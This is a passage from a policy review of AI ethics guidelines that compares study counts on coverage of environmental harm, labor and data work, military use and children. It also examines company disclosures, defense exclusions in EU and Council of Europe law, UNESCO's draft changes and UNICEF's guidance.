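| Lack of transparency | 163 (23.8%) | 72 (10.5%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16.4%) | 48 (7.0%) |
| Toxic content | 38 (5.6%) | 17 (2.5%) |
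| Environmental harm | 38 (5.6%) | 2 (0.3%) |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5.3%) | 7 (1.0%) |
| Centralization of power | 21 (3.1%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 (2.3%) | 0 |
| Interacting AI systems | 9 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Toxic content and environmental harm appear in the same number of documents, but 17 documents contain detailed measures on toxic content and only two contain detailed measures on environmental harm. Counting mentions alone would miss this difference. A few misclassified documents could not explain a gap this large.

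The table leaves out governance failure, which the model found in 267 documents. The scoring rules that Hung and colleagues published include a note, meant to prevent the earlier error, that a document counts only if it describes how governance might fail. Even so, 107 documents received the top score, more than for any other risk, and that number is hard to trust because the model is known to be biased toward governance language. If the model also over-counts other risks, the true figures for the environment and jobs are even lower than the table shows.

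Labor harms are uncommon here, as they were in the hand counts. Inequality and worse jobs, a category that includes job losses from automation, appears in about one document in 19, and the devaluation of human effort appears in one in 43.

National security is the most frequently mentioned of the 14 economic sectors that the team also tracked. It appears in 415 documents (61%), and 282 of these discuss in detail how to govern AI in that sector. But a document can discuss the armed forces at length without naming any harm that military AI might cause, and no risk category is specific to military use. Two categories cover weapons, one together with cyberattacks and the other together with dangerous capabilities such as deception and persuasion. An appendix to the paper swaps the definitions of the cyberattacks and fraud categories, probably through a layout error, because the names and counts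 agree elsewhere in the paper.

None of the 24 risks or 14 sectors is specific to children. The toxic content category covers child sexual abuse material along with hate speech, violence and profanity, so its count of 38 documents doesn't show how many mention children.

The law may address a harm even if coverage of it in AGORA is low, because the archive leaves out most laws that apply to everyone. For example, it would omit a pollution limit that covers data centers along with every other industrial site. Hung and colleagues make this point in general terms and add that they gave a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order.

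Most of the hand counts stop around 2019. This collection includes documents up to 2026, and environmental harm is still rare in them. The comparison is loose because these are government texts rather than statements of principle, but it suggests that the gap in coverage did not close as environmental harm became better known.

### Why the figures for sustainability differ

Published figures on sustainability show how much a count can depend on the method. The table lists six counts for sustainability or closely related subjects, from highest to lowest.

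| Study | What counted | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff (preprint) | "Common good, sustainability, well-being" | 15 of 21 | 71% |
| Gornet and colleagues | Keywords for sustainability | 159 of 436 | 36% |
| Jobin and colleagues | Sustainability, nature, energy | 14 of 84 | 17% |
| Hung and colleagues | Any mention of environmental harm from AI | 38 of 684 | 6% |
| Hagendorff (preprint) | "Hidden costs" of AI | 1 of 21 | 5% |
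| Hung and colleagues | Detailed measures against that harm | 2 of 684 | 0.3% |

Hagendorff's 71% is far above the 17% mainly because his row also includes the common good and well-being. Jobin and colleagues counted those under beneficence, which they found in 41 of their 84 documents. Combining beneficence with sustainability, which they found in 14, gives a rough equivalent of Hagendorff's row. The combined heading would cover between 41 and 55 documents (49% to 65%), depending on how many documents mention both.

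The match isn't exact, since beneficence also includes "peace" and plain "benefits". But it closes most of the gap, and the rest is one to five documents out of 21. Hagendorff's requirement of a paragraph of discussion can't explain the difference, because it should have lowered his figure.

The rise from 17% to the 36% found in MapAIE may partly reflect newer documents, but it may also reflect the change of method. The 36% comes from searching for the keywords of Jobin and colleagues, whose list includes "environment (nature)" and "resources (energy)". The words in brackets are instructions to a human reader, and software that searches for "environment" and "resources" will also match online environments and human resources. Gornet and colleagues acknowledge that the keywords are generic and that the original coders could judge each case. They do not report running the filter on the 73 documents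 that the two collections share, which would separate the effect of the method from that of the newer texts.

The 159 is also probably not a simple count of documents containing a keyword. The privacy filter matched 106 documents, but the word "privacy" appears in 305. The justice and fairness filter matched 78, although "fair" or "fairness" appears in 72% of the collection. The filters must have required more than a single keyword, but Gornet and colleagues don't state the rule. Other counts in the paper also conflict. It reports 43,669 occurrences of the phrase "artificial intelligence" but only 14,702 of the word "artificial".

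The share could also have the wrong denominator. The most widespread words in MapAIE, "use" and "data", appear in 331 of the 436 documents. It is hard to write about AI ethics without either word, so the software probably extracted little or no text from many of the other 105. If only 331 documents were readable, the share would be 159 of 331, or 48%, instead of 36%.

A guideline that recommends using AI to fight climate change can still get no tick in Hagendorff's row for hidden costs if it doesn't mention the energy AI uses. The row covers both labor and the environment, so its single tick is not purely environmental.

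Corrêa and colleagues seem to have cited this row as Hagendorff's result for sustainability. One in 21 is 4.76%, which becomes their 4% if the decimals are dropped instead of rounded. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarized the published version of the same study and reported 73% under the full label, "common good, sustainability, well-being". A reader relying on these two summaries would find both 4% and 73% for what looks like one topic in one study.

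The 5% and 6% figures come closest to measuring how often documents name environmental damage caused by AI, because both categories require the damage to come from AI itself. The 5% represents a single guideline. The 6% represents 38 documents, but these are American federal texts, and the researchers identified them with a model they had barely tested on this risk. The 17% figure is better suited to the looser question of how many principle documents treat sustainability as a value at all.

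## How the documents treat labor and the environment

When AI principle documents discuss labor, they mostly cover job losses, and the usual remedy is retraining. When they discuss the environment, they mostly present AI as a tool for protecting it. They contain much less about the pay and conditions of people who work under AI systems or help to build them, or about the energy, water and minerals that AI consumes.

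### Three kinds of labor harm

AI can harm workers in at least three ways. It can replace them. It can make their jobs worse when employers use it to assign tasks, set pay or monitor performance. It also depends on people to label data, rate outputs and moderate content, and this data work is often badly paid. These harms fall on different people. Retraining might help a translator who has lost clients to AI, but it does nothing for a courier whose app cuts her pay, or for someone who labels violent images for a few dollars a day.

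Most of the documents' discussion of labor is about job loss. Corrêa and colleagues found that the vast majority of documents concerned with workers recommended education and new skills to address unemployment caused by technology. Job loss was also one of the main worries in documents that named labor rights as a principle, so a document can count toward "labor rights" without mentioning pay, hours or the right to organize.

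In *Politics by Automatic Means?*, Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022) summarized how four official texts deal with work. The table sorts their summary by type of harm. A blank means the summary doesn't cover that harm, though the official text might.

| Text | Job loss | Workers managed by AI | Data work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) | Governments should prepare for "labor market transition" through skills and social dialogue | Workers should know when they are interacting with AI; governments should promote safety and job quality | |
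| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Skills, retraining and a "fair transition" for employees at risk | Governments should monitor AI's effect on labor rights | |
| European Parliament guidelines (2019) | Concern about the effect on the labor market | | |
| US executive order on AI in government (2020) | | | |

The transition clauses in the OECD and UNESCO texts are addressed to governments. Under them, if a company replaces its staff with software, the public pays for retraining, the workers have to retrain, and the company has few obligations. The clauses also do nothing for people who keep their jobs but have to work faster under closer surveillance.

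Cole and colleagues overstate their case when they write that questions of work are "conspicuously absent" from these guidelines. By their own account, three of the four texts discuss the subject. They also write that lists of people with a stake in AI rarely include workers, but the European text names workers as one of nine such groups. Their narrower complaint, that guidelines neglect job quality and working conditions, is better supported. They note that most standards for job quality, including those of the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), cover pay, the nature of the work, terms of employment, health and safety, work–life balance, and representation. The table includes safety and "social dialogue", which suggests representation, but not pay, contracts or working hours.

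A similar gap appears in academic research. A database search for "AI ethics" returned 2,922 results, and adding the word "work" cut this to 1,321. The second number is a poor measure of attention to labor, because researchers routinely call their own papers "this work". A detailed examination of the 309 results in the social sciences found only 58 that discussed AI ethics in relation to work and employment. There may be more in other fields, which were not examined as closely.

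### Principles written from the workers' side

Fairwork, a research project that sets standards for fair work and rates companies against them, developed ten principles for AI in the workplace in 2022. It spent a year consulting a wide range of organizations, including Uber, Microsoft, the ILO and an international federation of transport unions. *AI for Fair Work* (Cant, Graham and colleagues, 2022), the report on the project, also lists contributors from the Danish Metal-Workers Union, the German Trade Union Confederation and the Swedish Association of Graduate Engineers. The critique by Cole and colleagues came from the same researchers, so the principles don't independently confirm it, but they are a useful example of what drafters produce when they start with the subject of work.

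The ten principles cover all three labor harms. They address job loss by calling for workers to help redesign their own jobs, so that some of the gains from AI go into better work. They warn that management by AI can bring surveillance and more intense work. They also state that adding a human reviewer to an automated decision doesn't make it accountable, and that workers need the power to challenge the decision themselves. They address data work by stating that AI relies on "global networks of human labour, hardware production, and infrastructure", and by calling for organizations that buy AI to use their purchasing power to improve conditions throughout those networks.

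Fairwork keeps many of the usual headings but applies them to the workplace. It treats transparency as a worker's right to understand how AI affects her job, and privacy as a limit on the data organizations collect.

The OECD text and Fairwork's principles differ most in enforcement. The OECD text asks that workers be aware of AI, whereas Fairwork recommends putting the principles into practice through collective bargaining. Collective bargaining is a stronger remedy, but it only helps workers who can organize, which is difficult for people who label data alone at home through an online platform. Fairwork's principles are also voluntary, like most of the documents it criticizes.

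Unions have published their own principles. UNI Global Union, an international federation, issued its *Top 10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* in December 2017, early in the publishing wave. Jobin and colleagues included it in their sample and recorded its audience as unions and workers, but they had no heading for labor, so their results don't show how it treats jobs.

### Data work in the guidelines

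Guidelines cover data work less than any other labor harm. In Hagendorff's sample, only reports from AI Now discussed it along with AI's other hidden harms. Hagendorff points out that supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, needs people to label them, and he associates this work with low wages, poor conditions and psychological harm.

Most of the workers who label data for AI live in poorer countries. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites a forecast that the data-labeling market will reach $13.7 billion by 2030, and notes widespread reports that the industry has little concern for these workers' rights.

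The workers who annotate data also get little attention in more practical tools. Hagendorff recommended datasheets as an example of ethics that engineers can use. These are standard forms that describe what a dataset contains and how its creators collected and prepared it. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) objects that datasheets and similar forms focus on the data and its effect on the model, and rarely on the annotators. It argues that discussions of responsible AI should cover how annotators are recruited, trained and evaluated.

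Some researchers have started to examine working conditions directly. Fairwork reassessed the OECD principles with a focus on pay, conditions, management and representation, using case studies of Amazon in the United Kingdom and Sama, a data-labeling company, in Kenya and Uganda. Graham et al. (2025) describe how Fairwork scores working conditions at companies that train AI. A company that buys data work can check a supplier's score before it signs a contract, but it can't check a general promise to respect human rights in the same way.

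### Two meanings of sustainable AI

In 2021, the philosopher of technology Aimee van Wynsberghe distinguished two meanings of "sustainable AI". "AI for sustainability" means using AI to help the environment, for example by cutting waste in a factory. "The sustainability of AI" means reducing the damage that AI itself causes, for example by lowering the amount of electricity models need. DataEthics.eu's *Artificial intelligence power and sustainability* contrasts AI's ability to predict environmental impacts and make production more efficient with its carbon emissions and its use of minerals, water and land.

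Van Wynsberghe's definition of sustainable AI covers more than the environment. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) quotes the definition, under which AI should be "compatible with sustaining environmental resources for current and future generations", and also with a society's economic models and fundamental values. A document that promises sustainable AI may therefore contain very little about energy or water.

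Hagendorff observed that guidelines have mostly discussed the benefits of AI. They rarely mentioned costs such as lithium mining, electronic waste and unrecycled rare earth minerals. However, Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, credit the recommendations of the European Union's expert group on AI with acknowledging environmental concerns about both creating and using the technology. Corrêa and colleagues also mention environmental costs in their definition of sustainability, based on the wording of the documents they read.

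Documents devoted to the environment tend to cover AI's environmental impact in more detail. A report from the ITU (2025), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, calls for transparency on "energy, water, and material footprints at every lifecycle stage". Öko-Institut's *Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for Greenpeace Germany, covers energy, water and raw materials such as rare earths, and includes guidelines for sustainable AI. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of AI's environmental footprint, observes that scholars have also mostly treated AI ethics and sustainability separately, though some have recently begun to combine them.

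Timing partly explains why the documents neglect the environment. According to Lauwaert and Landuyt (2026), in *The ethics in sustainable AI*, studies of AI's environmental sustainability began to appear only in the past five years, after most of the documents in the larger counts had come out. Someone drafting principles in 2018 had little research to draw on. But timing doesn't explain the neglect of data work, since Hagendorff cited research on it from 2016 and 2017.

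*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026) examined the OECD's catalogue of tools and quality marks for trustworthy AI and found that sustainability was still underrepresented. Organizations have many tools for checking a model for bias, but far fewer for checking its environmental footprint.

Some environmental harm fits neither meaning of sustainable AI. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) uses its title phrase for applications of AI that damage the environment, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose an oil company uses AI to find new deposits. The model could be small and run entirely on solar power, and so satisfy a guideline about AI's own footprint. A guideline that encourages uses of AI that help the environment wouldn't cover it either. The article argues for examining how most existing AI applications affect the environment, which would be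 a much larger task than measuring the footprint of data centers.

### What companies report about the costs

A company might leave its environmental impact out of its AI principles because it reports it elsewhere. Readers can check this in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each one discloses about its main model. Three questions cover the energy, carbon emissions and water involved in building the model. Another covers how the company's data workers are paid, where they live and what protections they have.

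Ten of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed none of the key environmental information. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's own summary, specifies that they disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave both energy and water use for the final training run. AI21 Labs published energy and carbon figures in 2024 but not in 2025.

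Many of the companies train models on another company's computers and might not know how much energy they used. Wan and colleagues allowed for this. They generally gave credit to a company that said it lacked the information and named the supplier that had it, so the companies can't blame missing data for failing to get credit.

Meta, the third company to disclose something, estimated that training its Llama 4 models caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions by a location-based measure, which uses the mix of power on the local grid. By a market-based measure, which gives credit for buying clean energy, the total was zero. Either number would satisfy a principle that only requires companies to report their emissions.

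Company-wide sustainability reports contain more about the environment than AI principles do, but they rarely separate AI from the rest of the business. In *AI Greenwashing?*, Potasznik (2026) compared the environmental claims of Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Meta with evidence about minerals, energy, water and pollution. Microsoft's web page "Accelerate sustainability with AI" is about AI's benefits. In 2020 Microsoft pledged to cut its carbon emissions by more than half by 2030, but by 2023 they had risen by 29.1%. Its water withdrawals grew by more than 60% over the same three years, to about 13 billion liters. OpenAI had not published an environmental policy.

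The documents were least informative about minerals. Microsoft's 2025 report praised a recycling company that Microsoft had invested in as though the recycling were well under way, but the company did not plan to begin commercial operations in the United States until 2026. Amazon promoted recycled cobalt and rare earths in two consumer devices, one of them a Kindle with only 18% recycled content overall. Neither example has much to do with the chips in AI data centers.

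Some of Potasznik's accusations are weaker. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that an average query uses about 0.000085 gallons of water. Potasznik treats this figure as misleading and cites a calculation that 800 million users making one query a day would use 68,000 gallons a day. But that total is calculated from Altman's figure, so it can't show that the figure is wrong. Wan and colleagues object more convincingly that averages of this kind leave out training, and that outsiders can't work out the total because most companies don't publish how much people use their models.

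### Production and the finished product

Data work, mining, chip manufacturing and model training take place before anyone uses an AI system. Most of the common principles, such as fairness, explainability and security, apply to the finished system. A model could meet all of these standards even if underpaid workers labeled its data and coal plants powered its training.

Companies' disclosures follow a similar pattern. The average scores that Wan and colleagues report work out as follows:

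- 27% on the resources used to build the model (9.2 of 34 points);
- 46% on the model itself (13.8 of 30);
- 49% on how people use it and what happens after release (17.8 of 36).

All 13 companies published rules on permitted and prohibited uses. Midjourney and Mistral earned none of the 34 points for production, and Anthropic and OpenAI earned at most three each. IBM earned all 34, so companies can disclose this information.

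The distinction between production and product explains much of why labor and the environment are often missing, but not all of it. Job loss and bad management by AI come from using finished systems, which also takes electricity. In the same index, companies averaged only 29% on the impact of their models and 25% on usage data, about as low as their scores on production.

Some principles also cover how AI is produced. Corrêa and colleagues define privacy to include people's control over personal information that developers use as training data. A guideline can therefore protect the person in a photograph but not the person who labeled it. This suggests that whether a principle covers a harm depends on the harmed person's role as well as the stage at which the harm occurs. Cole and colleagues similarly argue that AI ethics considers people as citizens and consumers, but not as workers.

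### Whether existing law already covers these harms

A defender of the guidelines could reply that AI companies already have to obey labor and environmental law, so a document about AI doesn't need to repeat it. Daly and colleagues note more generally that many existing laws apply to AI and that guidelines often overlook them. Their open-ended list of these areas of law includes data protection, intellectual property and fundamental rights, but not labor or environmental law.

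Cole and colleagues argue that AI is "not that special" and resembles earlier technologies that changed the workplace. But they conclude that people working on AI ethics should still address labor, and should learn from the long history of thought about technology and labor.

Existing legal protection is a poor explanation for why drafters left these harms out. Privacy is one of the most common principles, even though a major European law has covered it since 2018. Daly and colleagues report that observers blamed India's lack of AI ethics guidelines on its lack of a data protection law, which suggests that laws can encourage principles instead of replacing them. The law may still protect people well enough, depending on the harm.

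Workers managed by algorithms are the best example in support of the reply. *Whose AI Dream?* quotes a Chinese rule that requires companies whose algorithms schedule work to protect workers' rights when they distribute orders, calculate pay, set hours, and reward or punish people. The rule mainly concerns gig workers, such as couriers, and is far more specific than anything in the OECD or UNESCO summaries. But it is a new rule written for algorithms, which suggests that regulators did not think general labor law was enough.

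The rule would do much less for data workers. It might cover a platform that hands out labeling tasks by algorithm, but probably not a labeling firm with human managers, and it doesn't address a foreign AI developer that buys the labels. That developer usually isn't the workers' employer, and they are protected by the law of the country where they live. Fairwork's principle on purchasing power is meant to fill this gap, since a company can require its suppliers to pay decently even where no law makes it do so.

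The reply is harder to defend for **the energy used to run AI models**. A general pollution limit doesn't reveal how much of a data center's energy went to a particular model, which customers would need to know to choose a less wasteful one. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act's documentation rules focus on the computing used in development and largely neglect the energy used afterward. For a popular model, this later use can be a large part of the total.

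The Act also doesn't require providers of high-risk AI to monitor the environmental impact of development. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) explains that Article 95 lets them assess and reduce environmental harm voluntarily, and that Article 112 allows for stricter requirements when the EU revises the law. For now, this part of the Act works much as a principle document does, naming the harm and leaving companies to decide what to do about it.

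## How the documents treat military use and children

Military use and children are rare in general AI principle documents partly because each subject has its own documents. Armed forces have published AI principles, and UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, has published guidance on AI and children. The separation is much sharper for the military, because lawmakers have expressly excluded defense from general rules on AI. General rules do apply to children but seldom contain much written with children in mind.

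### Defense exclusions in the law

The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both exclude defense from their scope. Both create legal obligations, so neither is a principle document, but the exclusions show how drafters leave military use to others and the reasons they give.

Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as worded in *Article 2*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The exclusion applies equally to private contractors and armies. If a company sells image-recognition software to farmers and an army later uses the same software to find targets, the Act covers the farmers' use but not the army's.

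The lawmakers gave their reasons in *Recital 24* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles. It cites the treaty article that leaves national security to the member states, and adds that defense policy is subject to public international law, which includes the laws of war.

International law restricts whom soldiers may attack, but that doesn't mean there are detailed rules for military AI. In *Legal Aspects of Military and Defence Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Jurić finds no lack of regulation in general, but says the EU has no binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Jurić also concludes that the legal framework shouldn't create obstacles that the defense industry can't overcome.

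The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, negotiators settled the wording in the final stage of talks, and national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate from public security, which it covers. Facial recognition at a demonstration might be covered or excluded, depending on whether the government describes the threat as ordinary crime or a danger to the state.

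The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, adopted the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in 2024. Under Article 3(4), matters of national defense "do not fall within the scope of this Convention". Article 3(2) contains a weaker exclusion for national security. A country that joins "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, human rights obligations and democratic institutions.

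Critics have focused on the national security clause. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a "blanket exemption", which overstates the case. The article quotes the clause as covering "national interests", but the official text says "national security interests", which is narrower, and includes the condition about international law. SecurityWeek makes the better objection that in a tense period a government can describe almost anything as national security. "Blanket exemption" would better describe the defense clause, which has no conditions.

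The European Commission (2025) attributes the defense clause to the Council of Europe's Statute, its 1949 founding treaty, which keeps national defense out of the organization's work. The AI convention repeats that limit, so the exclusion is very little evidence of how seriously its negotiators took the harm.

### How weapons left UNESCO's text

In November 2021, the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021). It has no defense exclusion, but it contains neither "weapon" nor "military". UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) did mention the subject.

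| | Draft, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ethical issues related to AI | Ethical issues related to AI, as far as they are within UNESCO's mandate |
| Weapons | "Weaponization" is in a list of ethical issues | "Dual use" and "security and policing" are in the list |
| Peaceful use | Not among the aims | Among the aims |
| Life-and-death decisions | A human should make the final decision | The same, plus a rule that people should not cede such decisions to AI |
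| Children | Provisions on robots, chatbots, long-term effects and participation | The same, plus children's rights in public awareness programs and attention to children in AI for health |

UNESCO's final text is arguably stronger than the draft on the decision to kill. It states that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", a sentence the draft lacked. A keyword search would suggest that UNESCO retreated, because the word "weaponization" appears only in the draft. The new rule may cover autonomous weapons, but it doesn't name them. It also allows exceptions and would apply equally to a hospital, so an army could argue that it was never meant for the battlefield.

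The expert group finished the draft after a public consultation that produced more than 50,000 comments, and the draft still included the word "weaponization." UNESCO then sent it to member states for written comments. The timing is consistent with governments wanting the word removed, but the two texts don't show who asked for the change or why.

UNESCO's mandate is a weak explanation for why its recommendation doesn't mention autonomous weapons. The agency works mainly on education, science, culture and communication, yet the recommendation has whole chapters on labor markets, health and the environment, for which the UN has other specialized agencies. It even covers tax policy for workers who lose their jobs to automation. UNESCO's constitution also gives it the purpose of contributing to peace and security.

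Legal limits help explain why the EU and the Council of Europe leave out military use, but they don't explain why companies, universities and professional bodies do. No treaty prevents a software company from mentioning weapons in its principles. Eight of the 22 guidelines in Hagendorff's study covered military use or an AI arms race, so organizations writing general principles could include the subject when they wanted to.

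### Principles written by military bodies

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" means the department will try to minimize unintended bias, and "traceable" means its staff should understand how the technology works and be able to audit it. "Governable" means people can detect unintended behavior and switch a system off. NATO adopted six similar principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

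Most of these headings would fit in a bank's AI principles. Governability is more specific than most civilian equivalents, because it includes the ability to deactivate a system already in use. Privacy, one of the most common civilian principles, has no heading in either list.

Neither list rules out any weapon or use of AI. Both cover how armed forces should build and operate AI, but not which tasks they should give it. An autonomous weapon could be reliable, traceable and easy to switch off, and many people would still think no one should build it. NATO's principle of lawfulness refers to the laws of war, which protect civilians, but those laws would apply without it.

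A researcher who read only the five principles would miss the more specific rules in a separate US defense directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", although the department has a lot of freedom to decide what "appropriate" means.

Governments have also held international summits on responsible military use of AI. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with a call to action that the United States and China both supported. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed document, which states that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. Neither text is legally binding or bans autonomous weapons, but the Seoul document is more concrete on military harm than almost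 anything in the general guidelines.

### Why the counts leave these documents out

Most of the hand counts stopped around 2019, before the American and NATO principles and the September 2020 first draft of UNICEF's guidance on AI and children. Specialized documents tended to follow the general ones, so these counts mostly covered general documents.

Selection rules exclude other documents. Corrêa and colleagues point out that Fjeld and colleagues left out documents on robotics, the best-known case, along with those on data science or a single application, such as facial recognition. Hagendorff also left out documents that concerned only one country, except for those from the United States and China. A defense ministry's principles almost always concern one country, so this rule would exclude Britain's or Australia's.

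| Rule | Studies that used it | Military documents it can remove | Children's documents it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robotics | Zeng, Hagendorff, Fjeld; Schiff for texts mainly on robots | Guidelines on armed drones | Guidelines on toy and companion robots |
| No narrow subjects or single applications | Schiff, Fjeld | Principles for autonomous weapons | Rules for educational software |
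| No documents limited to one country, with exceptions | Hagendorff | Most defense ministries' principles | National codes on children's data |
| No adopted laws | AlgorithmWatch | Laws with defense exclusions | Child protection laws |

These rules are sensible if the purpose is to learn what general documents, meaning those written for all uses of AI, contain. UNICEF's guidance doesn't change whether a general document mentions children. But the fact that general documents seldom mention children doesn't show that AI ethics has nothing on them, because specialized documents like UNICEF's do cover children.

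Adding the specialized documents that selection rules exclude wouldn't raise the totals much. Corrêa and colleagues read 200 documents and found that at least 11 (5.5%) covered children's rights, while 78% covered reliability. If a researcher added ten documents devoted to children, the minimum would rise to 21 of 210, or 10%. The selection rules therefore don't explain the gap in general documents.

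Military use can go uncounted because of a review's categories as well as its selection of documents. Corrêa and colleagues looked for robotics guidelines and included material from NATO, but they recorded principles, which they defined as the values, goals, commitments and rights that an institution lists. Children can have a category in this scheme because they have rights, but military use is an activity, so a document about it would be coded under the values it mentions. A NATO text that promises reliable and accountable AI would count toward reliability and accountability but not military use, even if the whole text were about war.

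### How general guidelines treat children

The most direct review of how AI guidelines treat children is by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and opportunities in translating ethical AI principles into practice for children*. They compared AI ethics guidelines with the UN's guidance on children's rights in the digital world, which has four main principles: non-discrimination, the child's best interests, the right to life and development, and respect for the child's views. They found that current frameworks either overlook the distinct role of children or treat them as a uniform group.

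They write that in many guidelines, one could replace "children" with "socially vulnerable groups" without much change in meaning. This substitution works well as a test, because a sentence whose meaning barely changes mentions children but contains nothing specific to them.

The Council of Europe's convention mentions children but sets no requirement specific to them. Under Article 18, countries are to "take due account of any specific needs and vulnerabilities" in relation to the rights of people with disabilities and of children. One could add elderly people or refugees to the sentence without changing what governments have to do. The article also leaves each country to work out what those needs are.

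One paragraph of the UNESCO document lists children with older people, people with disabilities and the ill, as examples of people who may need care from AI systems. Later paragraphs are more specific, calling for research on how long-term interaction with AI affects young people's minds, attention to AI that imitates human emotions when children are involved, and ways to include children in decisions about AI. A content analysis with a single category for "children" would count the UNESCO and Council of Europe documents the same way.

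Wang and colleagues found that many frameworks discussed children's privacy and proposed concrete measures, such as stricter default settings and collecting as little data as possible. Very few called for extra attention to accountability for systems that children might use. Privacy may have received more coverage because regulators had already worked out privacy rules for children's data that drafters could adopt.

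The university announced the article under a headline that suggests total neglect, *AI ethics are ignoring children, say Oxford Martin researchers* (Oxford Martin School, 2024), but Wang and colleagues describe the engagement with children as limited and accept that general principles remain valid for them. In an earlier study, *Informing Age-Appropriate AI*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues identified ten areas in which general AI frameworks align with codes for designing products for children. The overlap consists mostly of broad aims. Fairness and transparency matter to children as they do to adults, but difficulties arise in applying them.

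Corrêa and colleagues found that, among the North American documents they read, children's rights had fewer practical tools for developers than any other principle. But only about 2% of their whole collection offered practical tools, so the difference between the lowest-ranked principle and one in the middle could be one or two documents.

### Development, consent and dependence

Three facts about childhood create duties that a reference to vulnerable groups doesn't capture.

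Children's needs change as they develop, but many guidelines adopt the UN definition of a child as anyone under 18 without dividing it further. A principle that AI should explain its decisions means something different for a six-year-old than for a 16-year-old. Wang and colleagues argue that even age brackets are too crude, since children of the same age differ in ability, maturity and experience. They may be right about the ideal, but a company needs a rule it can apply to millions of users, and an age bracket is far better than treating everyone under 18 alike.

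**Children often can't give valid consent.** Many privacy principles rely on informed consent, which assumes that people can understand what they are agreeing to. Someone else has to decide for a young child. UNESCO's recommendation calls for informed consent to the use of personal data but has no rule on who consents for a child or when a teenager can decide for herself.

Children depend on adults, usually their parents, for protection, but a parent's interests can conflict with the child's. If a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that she is afraid of her father, a rule requiring the company to inform parents about worrying conversations would endanger her, even though it would protect many other children. Wang and colleagues found that AI ethics frameworks rarely discuss decisions that parents make on a child's behalf, and they warn that this lack of scrutiny may expose children to more risk.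 Medicine has long faced the same problem and tries to balance a child's confidentiality with parents' access to information.

Developers' product tests have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 188 AI systems for children, almost all of which had been judged only on technical measures such as accuracy. A filter can be highly accurate at identifying harmful images even if no one has checked whether the children who use it are better off. A duty to consider children's development would require a different kind of test, and engineers have no standard one.

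Specialized documents also have gaps. According to Wang and colleagues, guidance from UNICEF and the UK's data protection regulator concentrated on education, health, privacy and online safety, and covered too little about discrimination and legal accountability. It also tended to rest on the assumption that parents know more about technology than their children do. These criticisms predate UNICEF's latest revision.

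### What UNICEF's guidance adds

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* is addressed to governments and companies. UNICEF published a second version in 2021 and a third in December 2025. About half of its ten requirements have familiar headings, including safety, privacy, fairness and transparency, each with "for children" added. The others have less in common with general lists of AI principles, and include supporting children's development and well-being, preparing children for future developments in AI, and creating regulation and oversight centered on children.

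The third version added or expanded material on:

- AI companions, which are chatbots that children use for friendship or emotional support;
- child labor in the AI supply chain, and illegal content in training data;
- the environmental effects of AI, which UNICEF considers particularly important for children;
- AI-generated sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent;
- AI in armed conflict and cyber operations.

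Although UNICEF's document is specialized, its list includes labor, the environment and military use, the three other domains that general documents often leave out. UNICEF began with children and asked what could hurt them, while general documents usually begin with qualities of an AI system, such as transparency or security. Like UNICEF, Fairwork began with a group of people, in its case workers, and came to cover data work and supply chains.

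Other UN bodies have made similar connections. The ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) has the backing of the UN's labor organization, its disarmament office and its envoy for children and armed conflict, among others.

Unlike most publishers of principles, UNICEF also revised its guidance after asking governments and companies to try out a draft and report what worked. It produced separate guides for parents and teenagers, and for the third version it drew on a study with children and caregivers in 12 countries. This process probably made the guidance more practical, but the case studies came from willing partners, so they are little help in understanding companies that chose not to take part.

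UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* states that no country has comprehensive AI regulation specific to children. It argues that content filters, age checks and parental controls are necessary, but that relying on them alone treats children as an afterthought. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* notes that few jurisdictions have adopted measures specifically for chatbots.

### Whether separate documents are enough

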